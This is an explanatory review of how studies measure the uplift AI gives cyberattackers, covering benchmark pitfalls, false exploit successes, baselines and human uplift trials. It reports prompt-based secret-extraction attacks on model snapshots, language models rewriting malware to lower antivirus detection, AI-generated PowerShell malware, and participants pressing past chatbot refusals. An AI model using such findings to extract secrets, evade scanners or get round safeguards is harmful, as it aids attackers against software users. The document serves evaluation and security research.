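Most of these reviews cover work from before language models became common in security research. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the papers used models for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, and others tested the security of the models. Two reviewers independently rated each paper for nine pitfalls and then discussed their disagreements.

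Every paper had at least one pitfall. For each pitfall, the table shows how many papers had or likely had it, and how many of those discussed it.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected (of 72) | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings to models they did not test | 34 | 5 |
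| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model sees only part of it | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The results depend on one fixed or unsuitable prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on clues unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks internet training data for tampering | 20 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | An AI labels the data and nobody checks | 15 | 9 |
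| Model collapse | Training on AI-written data may degrade the model | 10 | 0 |

Overall, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid. For example, researchers who use a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data, but they can disclose this.

These counts depend partly on judgement. Of the 47 papers counted as having data leakage, 27 were included because leakage was likely, without direct evidence of it. The reviewers' initial agreement was moderate (an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The presence of a pitfall also doesn't mean that it changed a paper's conclusion. Evertz and colleagues ran their own experiments to find out how much damage the pitfalls can do.

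### How much the model version matters

One experiment repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose creators had named their model only as "GPT-4". Evertz and colleagues tried three snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model from particular dates:

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Share of hateful posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 77.2% | 41.0% |
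| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 82.5% | 61.5% |

The January 2024 version caught half as many hateful posts as the June 2023 version, apparently because it applied a stricter definition of hate. The first two rows show the problem even without GPT-4.1, which is arguably a separate model. Evertz and colleagues accept that better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

They found a similar effect in security tests. They gave models a secret and made 1,000 attempts per snapshot to extract it, using 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next, so a report that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and not the snapshot could have given either figure.

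For open-weight models, the name and date may not be enough either. People often compress, or quantize, these models to run them on cheaper hardware. Attacks on the full version of CodeLlama 7B succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with about 70% for a heavily compressed version. Two versions from different suppliers, both compressed to 4 bits, had success rates of 15% and 58%.

The same problem arises in model reports when several variants go through testing before release, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

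### How much leaked test data can add

To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues trained a small model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable code in three standard datasets. They then retrained it several times, adding more of the test questions to the training data each time. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. With 20% of the test set leaked, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11, an improvement that many papers would present as progress. It kept rising almost in a straight line as they leaked more.

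It is much harder to establish whether commercial models have this advantage. The team gave seven commercial and open models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the datasets, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. The team also found no trace of the relevant code repositories in the web archives listed as training data for GPT-3.

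They call this strong evidence against leakage, which seems too generous, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it word for word, and GPT-3's training data is a poor guide to what later models learned from. Their advice to use test material that appeared after the model's training data ends is more convincing. For offensive tests, this means using vulnerabilities first made public after that date. Otherwise the model may be repeating a published solution from its training data, which would still help an attacker but which anyone could find with a search engine.

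The other two experiments matter less for today's offensive tests. In one, about half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets were too long for models that could read only 512 tokens (pieces of text) at once. Current models can read far more. In the other, the team trained a small model on its own output for ten generations, and its code got worse.

### When a successful exploit is not a success

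Checking whether an AI really exploited a vulnerability is difficult. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, found 104 papers in which language models or AI agents reproduced or tested known vulnerabilities. Only 59 had a public artifact. Chen tried to run a sample of 18 artifacts. Ten worked unmodified, and one more worked after a small repair.

Chen then examined one benchmark in detail. Each of its 102 cases is supposed to reproduce a particular vulnerability from the CVE catalogue. In 58 cases the script contained the identifier of a different vulnerability, and some of those scripts did test the wrong one.

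Chen checked the reported successes with two negative controls. The first ran the same test on software in which the developers had already fixed the vulnerability. A genuine exploit should then fail, but the test still reported success in 20 of 30 cases. The second replaced the attack with harmless input. Of the 19 cases Chen tried, the test reported success in seven, correctly did not report success in nine, and gave no usable result in three. Only two cases in the whole benchmark passed every check, although Chen had not yet run every check on every case.

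In a pilot with 20 cases, the automatic scoring reported two false successes but also missed three real ones. A faulty scorer can therefore make an AI look less dangerous than it is.

The results show that a success message is weak evidence without a control. For known vulnerabilities, the control is often easy to run because a fixed version of the software usually exists. Chen describes the results as exploratory, and they come mostly from one benchmark, so they do not show how common false successes are elsewhere.

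### The claim that AI drove 80.83% of ransomware attacks

Some claims about offensive AI come from incident data. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk, released the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They analysed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, and attributed 80.83% of those recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI.

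The claim became stronger as it spread. That September an article on the school's website said that 80% of ransomware attacks now used AI, and security companies and news sites repeated the figure. But a group that uses AI may not use it in every attack. If a gang carried out 500 attacks and used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, all 500 would count as attacks by a group that uses AI, but only one would count as an attack that used AI.

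Security researchers then objected to the method. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors ransomware groups, wrote that the paper listed almost every major group as an AI user without evidence. It included Emotet, a malware operation that Beaumont said had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, ridiculed the method too. Beaumont also criticised the conflict of interest, since Safe Security had ties to the MIT researchers and stood to gain from alarm about AI attacks.

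MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn and said it was updating the work in response to recent reviews. The withdrawal leaves open how often criminals use AI, but copies of the 80% figure remain online.

Even if the study had been sound, it would have measured how many attackers use AI, not how much uplift AI gave them, because it did not compare groups using AI with similar groups that lacked it or with the same groups before they adopted it.

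### The disclosures that would have exposed these failures

Most of these problems would have been visible if the researchers had disclosed a few more facts. The table lists what a report on offensive uplift would need to include.

| Failure | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Missing or broken code | What the evaluators released, the software versions it needs, what they withheld and why, and when an outsider last ran it |
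| Unrepresentative targets | How the evaluators found and chose the targets, and which they excluded |
| Too few runs | The result of every run, including failures, with a margin of error |
| Weak baseline | What the baseline was, why it was suitable, and how much time and computing power each side had |
| Unidentified model | The exact version and safeguards behind each score |
| Leaked test data | When each vulnerability became public, and separate scores for those that postdate the training data |
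| False successes | Results on fixed software and harmless input, and how often a person confirmed the automatic score |
| Inflated incident counts | The rule for calling an attack AI-driven, and the evidence for each incident or a random sample |
| Conflict of interest | Who paid for the work, and what the researchers or their employers sell |

Few of these items would help an attacker. Evaluators can publish the number of runs, the rate of false successes and their sources of funding without describing any exploit. The main exceptions are details of unfixed vulnerabilities and the code that exploits them.

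An invented example shows how much such disclosures can change a result. A developer reports that Model Y exploited 24 of 40 known vulnerabilities, or 60%. When the evaluators repeat the tests on fixed software, eight of the successes prove false, which leaves 16, or 40%. Model Y exploited 15 of the 28 vulnerabilities that were public before its training data ended, but only one of the 12 that came later.

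The 60% figure suggested that the model could exploit most vulnerabilities. The remaining evidence is consistent with a model that mostly remembers published solutions, though the newer vulnerabilities may have been harder. One success in 12 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 38%, so the developer could not use that result to declare the model safe. The developer would need to test more new vulnerabilities before making either claim.

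## What should attacks written or found by AI be compared with?

After removing the false successes, as with Model Y's exploits, evaluators still need a baseline to tell how much the AI added. A baseline is the result that other people, tools or models achieve on the same task. The same test result can look like a large uplift against one baseline and no uplift against another. Much of the argument in 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking skills, was about which comparison was fair.

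### Baselines and the questions they answer

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written code for the same task | Does AI-written attack code work better or escape detection more often? | Whether attackers needed help writing it |
| Conventional tools | Does the AI add anything to the automation attackers already have? | Whether beginners find the AI easier to use |
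| Skilled people with equal time | Could an attacker get the same result by hiring an expert? | What people achieve when they work with the AI |
| Earlier or freely available models | Does this model add to what attackers can already get? | How much AI as a whole has added |
| Negative control, such as repaired software | Are the successes real? | Whether attackers could have done as well without AI |

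The right baseline depends on the policy claim. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it compares with the best model that attackers can already download. A government asking whether AI has made criminals more dangerous needs a comparison with what criminals can do without AI. A negative control doesn't measure attackers' alternatives, so evaluators need one of these baselines as well as a negative control.

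Comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose each new model raises attackers' success rate by 4 percentage points. Each increase looks small, but after five releases the rate has risen by 20 points. Developers can avoid this by also reporting the difference from a fixed baseline, such as people working without AI.

Evaluators often rely on an estimate when comparing AI with skilled people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This gives a sense of scale, but finding out how many experts would get stuck requires a control group of real people.

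### Matching the two sides

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) proposes a framework for "species-fair" comparisons. People and models get the same instructions, and their code runs in the same environment. Researchers match the model to people of comparable skill, such as students or senior developers, and check that the code works before assessing its security. The framework is for ordinary software, but the same conditions apply to attack code.

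Egli and Balebako's pilot study shows how easily sample selection can bias a comparison. Five OpenAI models attempted 13 programming exercises 60 times each, and 67% of the 3,900 attempts gave the correct answer. The human solutions all worked, but they came from public websites, including the top of a competition leaderboard. The pilot therefore compared some of the best human entries with every AI attempt, as Egli and Balebako acknowledge, so its results don't show that people succeed 100% of the time and AI 67%. Tests of offensive AI often have the opposite bias, when evaluators compare the AI's best result from many attempts with one attempt by a typical person.

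Giving people and models identical instructions can also be unfair. Some models replied with the answer to the exercise instead of a program that computed it, which the pilot counted as a failure. A person would probably have understood from the context that the task was to write code. Stating the required output explicitly to both people and models would fix this.

In the pilot, success also depended more on the exercise than on the model. Leaving the exercise out of the statistical analysis worsened its fit by 1,694 units, compared with 398 for leaving out the model. Part of that gap exists because there were 13 exercises and only five models. After adjusting for the number of categories, the figures are about 141 and 99. The results are still a reason not to compare a model's score on one set of tasks with people's scores on another.

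Effort is harder to match because it can mean time, attempts or money. In AISI's tests, every model could use up to 100 million tokens per run on a cyber range. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Giving each model the same token limit is a reasonable way to compare their abilities. But an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek 71 times, so a claim about what criminals can afford also needs a comparison at equal cost.

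### AI-written malware and the code it started from

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite ten pieces of Windows malware into 618 variants. The files were uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus scanners. The scanners' response to the original, human-written code is the natural baseline.

For that baseline, between 58.8% and 83.0% of scanners flagged the original malware, depending on the sample, and the average was about 69%. The researchers had selected samples that at least about 60% of scanners detected on VirusTotal or a similar service, so the baseline for malware in general might be lower.

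On average, 27.8% of scanners missed the AI-written variants of Dexter, a program that steals payment-card data, but 17.0% had already missed the original. The miss rate therefore rose by 10.8 percentage points, well under half of 27.8%. For another sample, the average detection rate hardly changed.

The problem was worse with machine-learning detectors. The researchers tried three, set to raise very few false alarms, and two flagged none of the ten originals. Any variant would have "evaded" those two, whoever wrote it. The researchers rightly left them out and reported results only for the third, using the four originals it had flagged.

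For those four samples, they also ran a conventional tool that alters malware without a language model. The table shows the share of VirusTotal scanners that flagged each version.

| Sample | Original | Altered by conventional tool | Rewritten by AI (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

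The AI lowered detection by an average of 6.1 percentage points compared with the originals and 2.4 points compared with the conventional tool, which did better than the AI for Fungus. This comparison isn't well matched either, because the tool produced only one variant per sample and targeted the machine-learning detector, not the scanners on VirusTotal. The AI's advantage might have been even smaller over a tool designed for those scanners.

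Two other facts make the results hard to interpret as uplift. First, rewritten malware is useful to an attacker only if it still works. Among the variants with lower detection, at least two-thirds still behaved like the original for four of the ten samples, and 20% to 56% did for the other six. Second, an expert on the team fixed the AI's code by hand when it would not compile. The results therefore describe an expert working with AI, but they were not compared with the same expert altering the same code for the same number of hours without AI.

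### A difference of five percentage points

Suppose evaluators test 100 AI-written samples and 100 human-written ones against a single scanner. The scanner misses 30 of the AI samples and 25 of the human ones. A headline could accurately state that 30% of AI-written malware gets past the scanner, but the uplift is at most the difference:

difference = 30% − 25% = 5 percentage points

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

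95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 6.3 ≈ −7 to +17 points

The result is compatible with AI samples getting through considerably more often, or somewhat less often, than human ones. The evaluators would need about 1,250 samples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

They would need even more if the samples were related. Variants of one program tend to pass or fail together, so 618 variants of ten programs give much less information than 618 separate programs. The formula above assumes independent samples, so the real interval for related samples would be wider.

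The source of the human samples can also affect the comparison. If they came from a public malware collection, antivirus companies have probably seen them already, while the AI samples are new. A difference in detection rates might then reflect only how new the code is. Evaluators could avoid this by commissioning new human-written code and keeping it private until the scans are over.

### Scripts that behave like real ones

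*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) paired each AI-written script with a real one. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows that attackers often use. The researchers trained small open-weight models on real malicious scripts and gave them written descriptions of other real scripts. They then ran each generated script and its real counterpart in identical copies of an isolated Windows machine.

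They recorded which of a set of published detection rules each script triggered, and measured the overlap as the number of rules both scripts triggered divided by the number at least one triggered. If the real script triggers five rules, and the generated one triggers four of those plus one other, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Across 212 pairs, the best model's scripts had a median overlap of 84.5% with the real ones, and 48.4% triggered exactly the same rules as their real counterparts.

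The real scripts also provide a baseline for the models' code quality. In a standard quality check, 44.0% of the best model's scripts passed without a warning, compared with 38.9% of the real scripts. The model's pass rate would look poor without this comparison, but by this measure its code was at least as tidy as the attackers'.

However, high similarity does not show uplift. The researchers had switched off the machine's defences, so the study did not test evasion. The descriptions went through the real scripts step by step, so the user already had to know what the malware should do. The study's sampling rule made nearly half of the test items single-line commands, which are presumably easier to reproduce than full scripts. The results support the claim that small models can turn a detailed plan into working malicious code. A claim about uplift would require a comparison with people working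 from the same descriptions without a model.

### How far behind are the free models?

Attackers can download open-weight models, remove their safeguards and run them in private, so these models are the obvious baseline for deciding whether to release a new model. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

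The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and the same token limit for every model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to sustain a long operation.

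A claim of uplift over open models can therefore go out of date. In February 2026 a developer could have said that Opus 4.6 helped attackers more than any open model, but by June that was no longer true for AISI's short tasks. Model reports should name the open model used as a baseline and give the date of the comparison. The gap may also widen again, since AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

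The true gap may be slightly shorter than estimated, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of those models, whereas a closed model may refuse an attacker's requests. For a release decision, the relevant comparison is therefore between the closed model with its safeguards on and an open model with none.

### CyberGym's check against repaired code

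*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software, has a negative control built into its scoring. The AI gets a description of a known vulnerability and the code from before developers fixed it. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which usually crashes the program.

The evaluators then run that input on both the old version and the repaired one. If only the old version crashes, the AI has reproduced the right vulnerability. If both crash, it has triggered a different flaw, which may still be a real discovery. Wang and colleagues examined such cases by hand and identified 15 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. They count these cases separately because the test measures whether the AI can reproduce a specific vulnerability.

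Without the repaired versions as a control, the benchmark could hardly distinguish one leading model from another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, cites Anthropic's finding that leading models cause a crash of some kind in more than 95% of cases.

It may not do so for much longer anyway. The best score in the original 2025 paper was 11.9%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst. The article notes that most published scores come from a level where the AI receives a description of the bug. These scores measure how well a model can reproduce a known vulnerability, so they can't show whether it would have found the vulnerability by itself.

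### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected companies and open-source developers early access through Project Glasswing. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for them to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

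Some of the evidence came from well-matched comparisons with older models. In one test, each model made a single attempt at about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten targets. The company also reported a large increase in working browser exploits. These results are good evidence of progress since Opus 4.6, though they don't show how Mythos Preview compares with human experts or conventional tools.

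The showcase discoveries are harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but they caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Testing whether an older model would have missed the bug would take another thousand runs.

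Anthropic partly extrapolated the total number of serious vulnerabilities. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues say that if this rate held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical.

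### One function or a whole file?

Within days, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the work. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE isolated the function containing one of Anthropic's showcase bugs, in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE gave eight small or inexpensive models this function with some background information and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the bug.

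The test shows that recognising this bug doesn't require Mythos Preview once somebody has found the right few lines. Fort acknowledges that it doesn't show the small models could have found those lines in a whole operating system. The results also varied by bug. Only one of the eight models fully explained the OpenBSD vulnerability, and another classified the code as secure.

A reader then tried an obvious control that AISLE had left out. He gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE retested six models on both versions, three times each, and published the results as an update on 9 April:

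| Model | Correct on the vulnerable code | Correct on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Together, the models were right about the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and about the repaired code in only 6. The last three models reported a vulnerability every time, so their success in the first test is no evidence that they understood the bug. GPT-OSS-120b is the exception, and its results support AISLE's argument that a cheap model can sometimes be enough.

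Repaired code is an especially hard control because it closely resembles the vulnerable version, so the models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Fort responds that the surrounding system matters because it has to filter out the models' mistakes. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because Mythos Preview should then be compared with AISLE's whole system, including the experts who built it, and not with a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

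Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models on the whole files instead. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with eight runs per model for each of the two bugs. No model gave a fully correct account of either bug in any of the 80 runs. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD bug, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs.

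When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the models did much better. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the FreeBSD problem and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing where to look, and AISLE's test had removed that step.

Semgrep's result doesn't prove that older models couldn't find the bugs. If a model fails in all eight runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 37%, at 95% confidence. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for someone who can run the model hundreds of times, and eight runs would miss such a bug 92% of the time. But Semgrep also made the task easier by pointing the models to the right file, which Anthropic's model had to find itself. The two experiments therefore differed in both effort and difficulty, and Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview under the conditions it used for the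 older models.

Scoring was also difficult. One DeepSeek response mentioned all three elements of the OpenBSD bug and would have earned full marks from a keyword check, but it concluded that the code was safe, so Semgrep marked it as a miss. Semgrep recommends that anyone who claims to have reproduced a discovery also report false positives, cost and consistency across runs.

### What happened at curl

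The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had used AI scanners for months before they received a Mythos Preview report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

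Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview produced fewer findings than those tools.

But the earlier tools scanned the code first, when it had more bugs to find. In a program with 100 bugs, tool A might find 80, which the developers then fix. Tool B could have found 90 of the original 100, including all of tool A's, but only 10 of those remain. A simple count gives tool A 80 bugs and tool B 10, although tool B is better. Stenberg makes the same point about the order of the scans and adds that curl is only one codebase, which may have been unusually hard for the model.

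The experience is better evidence about false positives. Anthropic reported none among certain bugs in another program, because a separate tool could confirm each memory error automatically. The curl report found no memory errors, so people had to judge the claims, and they rejected four of the five as vulnerabilities. Five claims are too few to estimate an error rate, and Stenberg says that the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the same report included barely any false positives. Still, the result shows that a low false-positive rate for one type of bug may not carry over to another.

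### More bugs or more money?

Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, so the model is an obvious possible cause.

Epoch AI argues that higher spending might explain much of the 262% increase in vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme. If the organisations spent 3.62 times as much on searching, a model no better than its predecessors could have produced the same increase, provided that each dollar still found as many bugs. Bugs usually get harder to find as a search goes on, so the spending would probably have had to rise by more than that. Without knowing what the organisations spent in 2025, nobody can work out how much of the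 increase came from the model.

The extra vulnerabilities are real whatever the cause, and the cause may hardly matter to people who have to patch software. It matters for a claim about uplift because, if older models could have found the same bugs with the same money, withholding Mythos Preview would do little to stop attackers from finding them.

A matched trial could settle the question. Researchers could take versions of several programs from before any AI scan and give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget on each program. The programs' developers would then judge the reports without knowing which model had written them. The bugs would have to be unpublished, so that neither model could have seen them in training.

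### Stronger evidence on exploits

Finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting vulnerabilities is much stronger than the evidence that it was better at finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI also suggests that some sceptics had seen little progress partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of the model.

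The size of a new model's lead over an older one depends on how well the evaluators tested the older one. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised the score for Opus 4.6 to 74%. The lead shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 9.1, although Mythos Preview's score had not changed. Developers have more reason to work hard on getting the best out of a new model than an old one, so model reports should describe the effort put into both.

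A stricter rule for counting successes can also increase one model's relative lead over another, even as it lowers both totals. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities. With identical prompts and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 36, a ratio of about six to one. The benchmark counts a success only if the model used the intended vulnerability, which reduced the totals to 157 and 15. The newer model, Mythos Preview, lost almost a third of its successes, but its lead grew to more than ten to one.

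## What do trials with human participants show that tests of the model alone cannot?

ExploitGym and similar tests measure what a model achieves without a human attacker. A person might get more from the model by correcting its mistakes, or less by asking poor questions and ignoring good answers. Human uplift studies can show which happens. Some trials published in 2026 found hardly any uplift, while one reported that AI made beginners about four times as accurate. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how the researchers designed the trials.

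### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide which attackers the participants should represent. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They report that researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students, professionals or domain experts. AI may help a beginner more than an expert, so a trial should recruit by skill tier and publish the limits of each tier. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set such limits for an Amazon trial on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but no completed degree in it.

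Randomly assigning participants to a treatment arm (with AI) or a control arm (without it) makes the two arms similar on average, even in unmeasured traits such as persistence.

The control arm normally keeps ordinary internet access, because real attackers have it. This makes it harder to keep AI out, since search engines now show AI answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants laptops and blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still reported occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may also use AI after hours or pass on what they learn to people in the other arm.

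This kind of contamination makes uplift look too small. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% with it. If a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI, that arm's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

Before the trial starts, the researchers register a time-stamped plan that specifies the primary endpoint (the outcome used to answer the main question) and the statistical test they will use. Without such a plan, they could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. If AI makes no difference and a trial has five independent endpoints, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

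Researchers can change a trial's plan if they disclose the change. Hong and colleagues replaced their statistical test and lowered the threshold for success on one task, but they made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI.

Scorers should not know which arm each result came from. Hong and colleagues mixed laboratory samples from both arms before assessing them. But participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from their expectations. Paskov and colleagues point out that these expectations are a problem for claims about the model's ability but may be part of realistic use, since attackers have expectations too.

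Amazon's trial shows why a control arm is worth including. Expert graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. A developer that looked only at the quality of the AI-assisted plans might have reported uplift for other types of attack too.

The trial also measured how much AI improved an existing plan, but with a weaker design. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day.

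### RAND's trial with lower-skilled attackers

The most informative trial for cyber offence is one RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned half of 157 participants to use AI and the other half to control groups without it. The participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains covering network operations, operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and had eight hours for the harder challenges. The AI arm used chatbots based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

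The differences in completion were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for the easiest chain and for speed were larger for novices:

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

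Aguirre and colleagues treat the larger effect on novices as limited evidence, which seems right. The speed comparison is especially uncertain because it includes only people who succeeded. If AI helps some slower participants finish, the finishers in the two arms are no longer similar, despite random assignment.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which a test of the models alone could not have shown. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills, motivation or both, which helped them carry on. If that is right, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than each person's chance of success. A trial that records only completed attacks would miss this. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the bottleneck steps, where a little help could lead to many more successes, and want regulators to require developers to report uplift.

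The trial also partly tested the models' safeguards. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed might therefore gain more than these participants did.

### AI agents on the same challenges

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. This time the researchers used Claude Code, a program in which Claude can run commands itself, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The AI solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the person supervising only had to deal with processes that got stuck.

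The trial measured how much chatbots from 2025 helped people who had to carry out the attacks themselves. In the retest, newer models carried out the attacks, so the retest does not show that the trial was wrong. Because RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

Together, the two studies provide more evidence about uplift than either does alone. The retest had no control arm, but the trial had already shown that people without AI almost never completed the harder chains, so an agent that completes them from simple prompts probably gives an unskilled attacker a large advantage. RAND did not test this directly with novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result, though they acknowledge that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting.

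The retest is also a limited measure of the models' skill. One model used progress that another model had already made on a target, so its success was not independent. Evaluators need to reset the target between runs. None of the targets had active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include them, because challenges of this kind are becoming too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

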